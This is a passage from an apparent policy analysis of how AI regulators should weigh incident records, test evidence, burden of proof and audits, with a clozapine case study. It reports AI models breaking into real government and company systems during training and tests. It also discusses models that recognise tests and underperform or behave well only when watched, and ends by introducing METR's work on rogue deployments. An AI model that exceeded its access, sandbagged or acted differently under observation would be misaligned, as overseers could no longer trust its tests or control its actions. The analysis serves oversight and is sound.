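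The rule of three would have made the forecast worse. In June nobody had yet searched OpenAI's training and evaluation runs for break-ins of this kind, so the detection rate was close to zero and the record supported no useful bound. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's later review covered billions of these runs. Applied to a billion runs without a known incident, the rule would have given an upper bound of three incidents per billion runs.

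#### Allowing for the delay

OpenAI notified the Australian government of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, taking up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to send the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September, according to Information Age, so a reviewer there would still have had no record of it a week after the government received notice.

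If every incident took three months to reach the regulator, a six-month history would contain only three months of usable evidence. Assuming a steady rate of incidents, the 0.3% bound for six months would double to 0.6%. Real delays vary, and the average among known incidents is probably shorter than the true average, because the slowest reports haven't arrived yet. A regulator who decides on 30 June should record that date and, in December, recount the incidents from the same six months, because the total may be very different by then.

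Details can change too. OpenAI said in its September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and officials repeated this when briefing their minister. By 29 September, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The first account may have been an honest description of an unfinished investigation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. That seems right, provided officials treat early details as provisional.

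#### What counts as an incident

Google knew about Gemini's three breaches for about seven weeks before the public did. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google decided that the breaches didn't require public disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. Google confirmed the breaches after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Jack Cable, the chief executive of the security company Corridor, objected that models were "doing actual cyberattacks".

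Under Google's definition, a developer could break into three companies' systems and truthfully report no incidents requiring disclosure. The regulator should therefore define an incident before asking for a count. For this risk, the definition could include any case in which a model enters a system without the owner's permission, even if it does no damage. Near misses of this kind are especially useful because they are more common than disasters.

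A developer that searches more thoroughly for incidents will usually report more of them. OpenAI now monitors training for unauthorised internet activity in real time, and in the week before the October hearing it alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. A rise in reports after such a change doesn't show that the models have become more dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic's report that it found no similar breaches of Australian government websites is stronger evidence than a June report of no incidents would have been, because Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. The evidence would be stronger still if Anthropic also reported what share of known break-ins its search could find.

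### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Even if the regulator found every incident, she would still have too little evidence about the most serious harms. To be 95% confident that fewer than one use in a million leads to disaster, she would need, by the rule of three, three million comparable uses without a disaster.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined this problem for aircraft and other machines on which lives depend. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

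Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer can infer if she begins with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If the period ahead, *t*, is as long as the failure-free period already observed, *t*₀, the chance of getting through it without a failure is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, there is a 50:50 chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An even chance of another billion hours without failure would require observing a billion first, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. Strong confidence therefore has to come mostly from other evidence. In one example, somebody who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to show a typical time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe the million-hour figure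 before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up 18 years later, that their basic message still held, but they rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so the main doubt could now be whether the test itself was trustworthy, for example whether it correctly recognised a failure.

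This matters for AI because a developer can cheaply generate three million artificial requests. Suppose the new classifier stops every dangerous one, but the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the artificial requests are nothing like real attacks, in which case 10% of real attacks would succeed. This possibility alone puts her estimate of the chance that a real attack succeeds at 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Another three million requests of the same kind would not lower it.

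Adding a second safeguard helps, but usually by less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If the classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests and the model fails to refuse 10%, the two together let through 1% only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. A cleverly disguised request may likewise get past both the model and the classifier.

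British nuclear regulators dealt with the uncertainty by limiting how reliable a plant's safety analysis could assume software to be. Under their guidelines at the time, the analysis could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed. An AI regulator could set a similar limit on the assumed reliability of any classifier, however well it performs in tests. A developer that needed a lower risk would then have to add another kind of protection, such as checking who its customers are.

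### Old records and new models

All these calculations assume that future uses will be like past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same program can perform very differently for different users. They found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, so an observer can't say how much one product's record should count for the next.

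Suppose the old biology model has 10,000 uses without an incident and its successor has 200. Combining the two records gives an upper bound on the incident rate of about 0.03%, while the successor's record alone gives 1.5%, 50 times higher. Which bound is more appropriate depends on how much the developer changed the model, and the regulator should ask to see both. If the developer wants the regulator to use the lower one, it should explain why the new model is no better at biology than the old one and why its users will behave the same way.

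A developer's general record of safe releases is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An observer who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed in all *n* trials should estimate the probability of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models in a row, her estimate that the sixth will be safe should therefore be 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this kind of estimate is probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones.

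Repairs create a further problem, because an engineer who corrects one fault may introduce another, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in a repair has to come largely from a new period without failures. A developer that retrains its classifier after every jailbreak may never have a long record for any single version. It can reduce the problem by rerunning a fixed set of old attacks after each change, which at least shows whether earlier weaknesses have returned.

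AI models change much faster than aircraft controls. A forecast for Astra based on GPT-5.6 Sol's record in OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face attack would have greatly overstated the danger, but a forecast based on an earlier model could just as easily understate it. *Trust but Verify* predicts that incidents such as unauthorised access to databases will become more frequent and consequential as models become more capable. If so, an upper bound on risk based on last year's models will tend to be too low.

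### Models that recognise tests

A developer can make up for a short record with thousands of tests only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on this condition, using a hypothetical coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tests, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. After 1,000 clean results, the chance that the assistant is misaligned would therefore be less than 1 in 20,000.

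If a misaligned assistant could always tell a test from real use, it might behave well in every test, and the 1,000 clean results would leave the chance of misalignment at 50%. Suppose instead that the reviewer thinks one in five misaligned assistants could recognise the tests, and that the others would behave as in the first calculation. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of misalignment is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, and another 10,000 tests would hardly change it.

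Kovařík and colleagues also consider a misaligned assistant that can't tell tests from real use and gains nothing from release unless it misbehaves. To avoid detection, it has to limit its misbehaviour in both. In their example, it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times in 10,000 real uses. Realistic tests therefore catch many bad models and limit the damage from the rest. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that these models are simple, and real systems may not calculate this way at all.

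Some evidence suggests that models can recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote during a biology test in which documentation stated that a high score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that this seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct ones. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might also recognise tests.

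The break-ins of 2026 suggest that models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the companies' websites were part of its exercise, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By Google's account, Gemini stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting it had reached real data, and that an OpenAI model wrongly assumed its target was still part of a simulation. These cases show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it takes its surroundings to be real, and that the effect differs between models, but they don't show how often models recognise tests.

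For the biology classifier, the greatest danger is in the tests with the safeguard switched off, which were supposed to provide evidence about *R*₀. A model that gives dangerous help in such a test clearly has the ability, but one that gives none may either lack the ability or have recognised the test and performed below its ability. The developer's case for removing the classifier would rest on the model giving no dangerous help, which is the less reliable result. Before accepting that case, the regulator should ask whether the model does equally well on ordinary biology questions in tests and in real use, and whether experts who tried hard to draw out its full ability got the same result.

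## Who must prove what, and what happens when the evidence is insufficient

Even a careful forecast may leave the regulator with a wide range for *R*₀, the risk without the biology classifier. She still has to decide, and her decision may depend more on the rule for handling doubt than on the evidence.

### When a measure is worth keeping

A safety measure is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let *R*₁ be the risk with the measure, *L* the loss if the harm happens, and *C* the cost of keeping the measure over the same period. The regulator should keep it if:

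(*R*₀ − *R*₁) × *L* > *C*

The classifier's drawbacks include unanswered questions from nurses and students and lost sales for the developer. Suppose these drawbacks total 1, the loss if the harm it is meant to prevent occurs is 100 in the same units, and the risk of that harm with the classifier is 1%. The regulator thinks the risk without it could be from 1.2% to 10%.

| Risk without the classifier | Harm prevented | Harm prevented minus cost |
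|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 |

The classifier is worth keeping only if the risk without it is above 2%. The evidence can't rule out a risk as low as 1.2% or as high as 10%, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer will fail if it has to prove that the classifier isn't worth keeping, and the regulator will fail if she has to prove that it is.

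Mukundan and colleagues, writing about AI systems that judge people, suggest that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under all of them. If the range had been 3% to 10%, the regulator should have kept the classifier regardless of who had the burden of proof. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the classifier would be worth keeping at any risk above 1.1%, which covers the entire original range.

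### Burden, standard and default outcome

Disputes about the burden of proof are often also about the standard of proof and the default outcome. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The default outcome is what happens to the safety measure if nobody proves anything or nobody decides.

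To see how the standard works, suppose that the risk without the classifier is either 1.2% or 10%. Lifting the classifier causes a net loss of 8 if the risk is 10%, while keeping it causes a net loss of 0.8 if the risk is 1.2%. Since the loss from wrongly lifting it is ten times as large, the regulator should lift it only if the low figure is at least ten times as likely as the high one, which means the low figure must have a probability of at least about 91%.

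Suppose the evidence makes the low figure 80% likely and the developer has the burden of proof. The developer wins if it only has to show that the low figure is more likely than not, but loses if it has to show that the figure is at least 91% likely. Moving the burden to the regulator would not change the second result if the regulator only had to show a 9% chance that the high figure was right, because the two tests set the same threshold. The burden would still affect who has to gather the evidence and who loses if neither side gathers it.

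A default outcome can undo both of the other choices. A law could require the developer to reach 91% but grant its request automatically if the regulator doesn't reply within 60 days. An overworked regulator would then end up lifting restrictions that no developer had justified. (Trade law avoids some of this by setting different defaults for a silent domestic industry and a silent exporter.)

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes emergency orders with rules for who must prove the case, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if a court doesn't rule. An order to halt a dangerous activity would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would have to produce "substantial evidence" of present or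 imminent severe harm. If the court didn't rule within a fixed period, the order would lapse. American courts usually treat substantial evidence as less than proof that something is more likely than not. If ARI intends that meaning, the government could win with fairly modest evidence but would have to assemble it quickly.

### Requiring the developer to show that lifting is safe

The developer holds most of the evidence and benefits if the restriction is lifted. If it has to make the case for lifting the restriction, it has a reason to share that evidence.

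Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that an institution relying on an inference about a person should have to support it, since the person may be unable to disprove it. When the evidence is insufficient, they would have the institution gather more, narrow the use or hold off. For the biology model, this could mean approving the looser classifier for a few vetted hospitals and keeping the strict one for everyone else. ARI's blueprint is stricter and would halt further development or deployment while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate.

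The main objection to making developers prove that a restriction is safe to lift is that it leads to over-blocking, because the test ignores the benefit lost by keeping the restriction. If the true risk without the classifier were 1.2%, keeping it would lose 1 unit of benefit to prevent 0.2 units of harm, yet the developer still couldn't show that lifting it was free of risk. Some of the lost benefit is also hard to see. A nurse who gives up after one blocked question appears in the logs as a single fallback, and a hospital that never bought the product doesn't appear at all. The developer should therefore have to show that the added risk of lifting the restriction is small enough to be justified by the benefit, a demanding test that a good classifier can still pass.

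Restrictions can also become entrenched. Under ARI's blueprint, officials could relax technical standards as safety science improves, but they could never give the public a smaller safety margin than in the previous cycle. This rule would stop companies from quietly weakening their commitments, but it would also stop officials from correcting a margin they had set too high because they knew little at the time.

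#### How the standard affects the evidence

A very high standard can leave the regulator with less evidence. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a firm that pays for research bit by bit to persuade a regulator, such as a drug agency, to approve its product. Because the firm pays, the approval rule affects how much research it does.

A much simpler example shows the effect. A developer thinks its new classifier is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. An adequate classifier passes every test, and an inadequate one passes each test half the time. Approval is worth six times as much to the developer as one test costs. The developer stops testing after the first failure.

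| Clean tests required | Average number of tests run | Developer's expected profit, in test costs | Approved classifiers that are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None approved |

Requiring more tests, up to four, produces more evidence and fewer bad approvals. If the regulator requires five, the developer expects to lose money by seeking approval, so it runs none. The old classifier still protects the public, but the regulator learns nothing about the new one, and users don't get it even if it is better. The regulator could keep the five-test standard and still get the evidence by paying half the cost of each test.

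Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does best by leaving the decision to the firm. This finding gives little support for letting the biology developer decide alone, because running a classifier on a fixed set of requests costs much less than a drug trial.

### Requiring the regulator to justify the restriction

A government that restricts what people can do should normally have to justify the restriction, and keep justifying it as circumstances change. Otherwise a precaution adopted in a hurry can last for decades because nobody can prove it is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues quote several people who want strong evidence before governments act on AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with existing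 computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

These arguments were about new rules, but they also apply to existing ones. A regulator does need to know what a restriction adds. Evidence that the biology model is dangerous doesn't justify a classifier that attackers can easily bypass, because *R*₀ and *R*₁ would then be almost equal.

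If the regulator has the burden of proof, the developer gains by not looking for danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later count against them in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as an example of the legal trouble a company can face over risks it has discussed internally. A developer that never tests its model with the safety classifier switched off creates no such document, and the regulator then lacks the evidence she needs to keep the classifier.

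The evidence may also arrive too late. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A regulator who had to show past harm could not have justified grounding the shuttle before its last flight.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it, for example by requiring tests, records or registration. They suggest that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. Under this approach, the regulator could be required to justify keeping the classifier, but the developer would have to test it and keep records regardless.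 The developer would then gain much less by not looking for evidence. The approach depends on Casper and colleagues' claim that process rules are usually much less burdensome, which isn't always true.

### Letting the measure lapse unless someone renews it

An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether to renew a measure. This is especially useful for measures that officials adopt in an emergency, when they have little evidence and expect to know more soon. But a measure can also lapse because the regulator is short of staff or the developer withholds the evidence needed to renew it.

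The effect of a missed deadline depends on what expires. If the order imposing the classifier expires, the developer can switch the classifier off. If the safety case for a looser classifier expires, the developer loses permission to use it and has to return to the strict one. The second arrangement gives the developer a strong reason to supply evidence on time, so for serious risks it is usually better to put the expiry date on the permission.

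The decision rule can help set the date of the next reassessment. Suppose the risk without the classifier is 1.2% today, which is low enough to justify lifting it, but product updates double that risk every six months. The risk will pass the break-even point of 2% after about 4.4 months. A decision to lift the classifier for a year would be wrong for most of that year, even though it was right when it was made. The regulator won't know the growth rate this precisely, but she can ask the developer what rate it has assumed.

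An end date doesn't help with sudden changes, so a safety case also needs triggers that end it early. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to name such events. For medical AI, Mukundan and colleagues give the examples of a new model, a new patient population and a new workflow. They also want institutions to say in advance who can suspend use and how the institution will reconsider earlier decisions. For the biology classifier, the developer could add triggers for giving the model access to laboratory equipment and for opening the service to anonymous customers.

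The developer will usually be the first to know when one of these events has happened. A trigger that depends on the developer's report is weaker than one that outsiders can observe, such as the release of a new model.

#### A nine-year sunset

Under ARI's proposal, the whole system of regulation would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Officials would review each function's performance at different times during the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each function before the system expired.

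Nine years is long enough for regulators to hire staff and collect useful evidence, and staggered reviews should keep Congress from having to examine everything at once. But the European Code requires a review of leading models every six months, which amounts to eighteen reviews in the same period. Nine years is a reasonable interval for reviewing whether the government needs a regulator of this kind, but it is far too long for deciding whether a particular classifier is still needed.

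The sunset also fits badly with ARI's rule on safety margins. For nine years, officials could not lower a margin, even with good evidence that it was too high. If Congress then failed to act, all the margins would disappear together, including those still necessary. A legislature can fail to renew a law for reasons unrelated to its merits, as when members agree on most of a bill but not on whether it should override state law.

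Congress would find nine years without a serious incident as hard to interpret as the biology regulator finds six clean months. But it would have better evidence under ARI's blueprint than under most sunset clauses, because government examiners would have been testing models throughout.

### Easing the restriction in steps

The regulator can loosen the strict classifier a little rather than keep it as it is or remove it, then observe the results and reverse the change if they are bad. A small step limits the damage from a mistake and produces some direct evidence about *R*₀. It also gives the developer and its users part of what they want without requiring them to prove everything first.

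However, some harms can't be reversed. Restoring the classifier won't take back instructions an attacker has already copied, and a developer can't recall model weights it has released. Relaxing restrictions in steps works much better for topics like everyday health questions, where a few bad answers would only be a nuisance.

The regulator also learns little about the risk of rare disasters when safeguards are relaxed in small steps. Suppose one step would raise the chance of a serious attack in the next six months from 1% to 1.9%. The chance of no attack would fall only from 99% to 98.1%, so six months without one would be weak evidence that the step was safe. Ten such steps could raise the risk to 10% without her ever seeing a warning. At each step she should therefore examine near misses, jailbreak tests and requests that the older classifier would have blocked, and compare the results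 with those from before the first step as well as those from before the most recent one.

She should also set the conditions for reversing a step before it begins, because the developer will resist a reversal more once thousands of users are used to the looser version.

### The clozapine monitoring programme

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to choose between similar positions when it reconsidered a safety programme for clozapine, the only drug it has approved for patients whose schizophrenia doesn't respond to other treatment. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of these patients responded to clozapine, compared with 4% on an older drug. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests can detect it early enough to stop treatment.

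The FDA approved the drug in 1989 with restrictions. Under a shared programme that began in 2015, doctors and pharmacies needed certification, patients had to enrol, and doctors had to report blood test results before a pharmacy could supply the drug. The tests were weekly for six months, fortnightly for the next six, and monthly after that.

The rule was strict as written, but Farchione (2024) acknowledged in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, her presentation to the FDA's advisers, that the programme had never been fully put into practice. In 2016 the drug's makers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the system required a current test result. The FDA never enforced that requirement. It stopped enforcing most of the others in November 2021, after a botched update to the system disrupted patients' access to the drug.

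#### The makers' reports and the outside data

The makers ran the programme and reported on it to the FDA. CPMG, the group they had formed, lists eight companies in its *Briefing Document Clozapine REMS* (2024). Their reports suggested that patients in the programme were getting the required blood tests. CPMG also said in its presentation that enrolment and certification met or exceeded earlier levels.

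The FDA considered the makers' reports insufficient because the reports couldn't establish how often severe neutropenia occurred, what happened to the patients, or how closely doctors followed the testing schedule. Since the 2021 update, the makers had been unable to confirm reports of severe neutropenia. They also had figures only for patients whose doctors took part, about 65% to 70% of outpatients in a given month.

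The FDA therefore used evidence from elsewhere. It worked with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and used its own Sentinel system, which draws on health insurance data.

| Source | What it covered | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham | 16,873 new clozapine patients and as many on olanzapine, a similar drug | 2.2 hospital stays linked to neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years on clozapine in the first six months, against 0.2 on olanzapine |
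| VA | 6,488 patients, 1999–2023 | 0.4% had severe neutropenia within a year; two deaths involved it |
| Brigham and Sentinel insurance data | Blood tests during treatment | About 20% had no recorded test in the first six months |

The first two studies confirmed that the danger was real. The insurance data showed that many patients went untested during the riskiest months, which the makers' reports had missed. Insurers may not have recorded some tests, but the gap in testing is too large to ignore. The makers' reports had made the programme look more effective than it was, so one-sided evidence can also bias a decision in favour of a restriction.

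#### The risk that nobody could estimate

The case for blood tests was strong. In a Finnish study from 1977, before regular monitoring, clozapine caused about 2.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 100 patient-years, and 44% of the affected patients died, or roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 patient-years. In later studies with monitoring, at most 1.3% of patients developed the condition within a year and at most 6% of those died, or fewer than 0.1 deaths per 100 patients.

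Testing may therefore prevent about one death per 100 patient-years, although the Finnish figure comes from a single old study. But the FDA was deciding whether to keep the programme, and doctors could continue testing without it, so the programme's benefit depended on how many patients would miss their tests if nobody required the results. Ending the programme would cause about one extra death per 10,000 patient-years if 1% of patients missed their tests, and about 20 if 20% did.

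Farchione told the advisers that neither the FDA nor the makers had been able to determine how much the programme reduced the risk. The insurance data weren't enough to determine this either. Sentinel's figures on testing ended in October 2021, just before the FDA suspended most of the requirements, so they didn't cover what doctors did afterwards. In those figures, the share of treatment periods without any test in the first six months rose from about 16% in 2010–2015 to 22% in 2020–2021. The pandemic may explain part of that increase, since the FDA let doctors skip tests from March 2020.

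The programme's drawbacks were clearer but also uncertain. About 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other treatment. The programme can't explain the whole gap, because clozapine has other serious side effects and many patients dislike frequent blood tests. In a survey by Brigham, 60% of the doctors who responded agreed that the requirements had often delayed treatment, but only 26% of those contacted responded.

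The FDA also had to correct its account of how full enforcement would have affected patients. Its briefing document had suggested, using the makers' data, that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In an erratum, FDA (2024) replaced this with a statement that exceptions to the rules had given 64,208 patients access to the drug. The new figure counts people who got the drug, so it doesn't show how many would otherwise have gone without it. Regulators should check estimates of the harm a restriction causes as carefully as estimates of the risk it prevents.

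#### The vote and the removal

In November 2024 the FDA asked 15 advisers whether it was "necessary to ensure safe use" for doctors to document test results through the programme and for pharmacies to verify them. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), they voted 14 to 1 that it wasn't, and by the same margin that the programme's training for doctors wasn't necessary. Most of them expected doctors to keep testing, and thought the requirements obstructed treatment without adding much safety.

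The wording of the question put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep the programme. An adviser who was unsure whether it saved lives could easily vote that it wasn't necessary. If the FDA had asked whether the evidence showed that ending the programme was safe, the same adviser might also have voted no.

Walter Dunn, a psychiatrist at a VA medical centre in Los Angeles, was the dissenter in the first vote, according to PsychiatryOnline. He wanted to keep a monitoring requirement for the first 18 weeks of treatment, when the risk is highest, but would have accepted a simpler system and exceptions for patients who faced an absolute barrier to care. His proposal would have relieved long-term patients of the burden while keeping the requirement for the period when it was most likely to save lives. However, it would have done less to reduce some of the delays that worried the other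 advisers, which happened when patients were trying to start treatment.

In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the clozapine REMS programme (Psychiatric News, *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, 2025). It formally ended the programme on 13 June. In its August notice, FDA (2025) kept the prominent warning on the drug's label, added a new guide for patients and told doctors to continue the blood tests. The notice gives no number of deaths or rate of missed tests that would bring the programme back.

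#### How each position would have decided the case

| Position | Likely result on the evidence of November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Makers must show that ending the programme is safe | It stays, because nobody knows how many patients would miss their tests |
| FDA must justify keeping it | It ends, because nobody can show how much harm it prevents |
| It lapses unless the FDA renews it | It ends, probably years earlier if the FDA had set a date in 2015 |
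| FDA eases it in steps | It continues for the first 18 weeks, and the FDA compares testing before and after that point |

The FDA's decision was close to the second row, and it was probably right. The programme was already largely unenforced, so ending it removed less protection than the rules would have provided if enforced, and the patients it obstructed were often very ill. But the FDA could have learned more by ending the programme first in some regions, or by committing to repeat the Sentinel analysis after a year.

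The case also suggests that process rules can deny many patients a drug, even though they seem much milder than a ban. The clozapine programme mostly required people to complete training, enrol and report test results, but the drug's makers estimated that enforcing one reporting requirement would have cut off half the patients.

An AI regulator should be slower to accept the burden of proof that the FDA accepted. A patient who takes clozapine gets both its benefits and its risks, and can discuss them with a doctor. If the biology classifier fails, most of the victims will be people who never used the model. The FDA could also check the drug makers' reports against hospital and insurance records the makers didn't control, whereas the developer of a closed AI model holds most of the equivalent records.

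## Outside access, audits and auditors' incentives

Outsiders who want to check the records behind a closed AI model usually need access from the company that holds them. What they find depends on how much the developer lets them see and on what the outsiders stand to lose by reporting bad news.

### Four kinds of check

An outsider can read the developer's report, question staff and see unpublished material, run new tests, or work inside the company and watch what people do. Suppose the developer of the biology classifier reports that its new version misses 2% of dangerous requests.

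Someone who only reads the report may notice that the 2% figure comes from 50 requests, all in English. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found serious weaknesses this way. But a reader can't tell whether the figure is true, or whether the developer ran four other tests and left them out.

Questions and internal documents are better for finding omissions. METR learned of Opus 4.6's low score for rare misbehaviour only because it asked. But a reviewer has to know what to ask, and the answers still come from the developer. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports before it learned that one employee had never answered a crucial survey question.

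New tests can show that a figure is false, and they produce evidence that doesn't come from the developer. How likely they are to catch errors depends largely on who chooses them. Suppose the developer ran 100 tests and misreported five. An auditor who repeats ten at random has only about a 42% chance of including any of the five, and would have to repeat 45 for a 95% chance. If the developer picks the ten, the chance could be zero. Even accurate tests have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

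Someone working inside the company can notice things that are never written down, such as a test that staff decided not to run or a worry that engineers mention in conversation. They can also see whether all traffic passes through the classifier.

| Check | False statements | Omissions | One-sided record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Finds contradictions | Finds obvious gaps | No new evidence |
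| Questions and unpublished material | Finds some, if documents disagree | Finds many, if the reviewer knows what to ask | Adds evidence, but from the developer |
| New tests | Finds them where the claim is testable | May find an unreported danger, but not a hidden document | Adds independent evidence |
| Working inside | Finds many | Finds most, including tests nobody ran | Adds direct observation |

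These checks add little to a default record unless the law compels the developer to cooperate. A company that ignores a regulator's letter is unlikely to let the regulator's auditor work on its premises, although the auditor can still test whatever the company sells to the public.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The paper calls the cost estimates below very uncertain.

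| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
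| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Safety cases, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant internal messages | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
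| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

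An AAL-1 audit could measure the biology classifier's miss rate and test the model with the classifier off, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the developer had run five tests and reported only the best. A regulator who suspects that kind of selection needs AAL-2, where auditors repeat some of the company's tests and compare its written procedures with what staff do. Auditors at that level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

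An audit that takes months works better for a company's general practices than for a classifier that may change next week. The paper therefore recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold, and that automated monitoring be used between full audits.

These levels are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether an AAL-2 audit catches most cherry-picking. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and might gain from greater demand for audits. Their experience makes the paper's description of current practice more credible, but the case for buying more audits would be stronger with evidence of how well audits find planted errors.

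#### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) deals with a narrower job, which is checking whether a company follows the safety framework it has published. The company has six choices to make:

- who conducts the review
- which sources of information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
- what the company or reviewer discloses to outsiders
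- how the findings affect development and deployment
- when the review takes place.

For each choice, the paper suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. A company could therefore give a reviewer extensive access but publish very little, or the reverse. According to the paper, reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but they also cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation.

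A compliance review could establish whether the biology developer followed its own procedure before loosening the classifier, but not whether the procedure was any good. A review that begins after users have the looser version can't prevent a bad decision. It is useful mainly if the developer has promised to reverse the change when the findings are unfavourable.

### METR's report on four companies

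For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Because METR assessed what the companies were doing during a set period, it could examine unreleased models.

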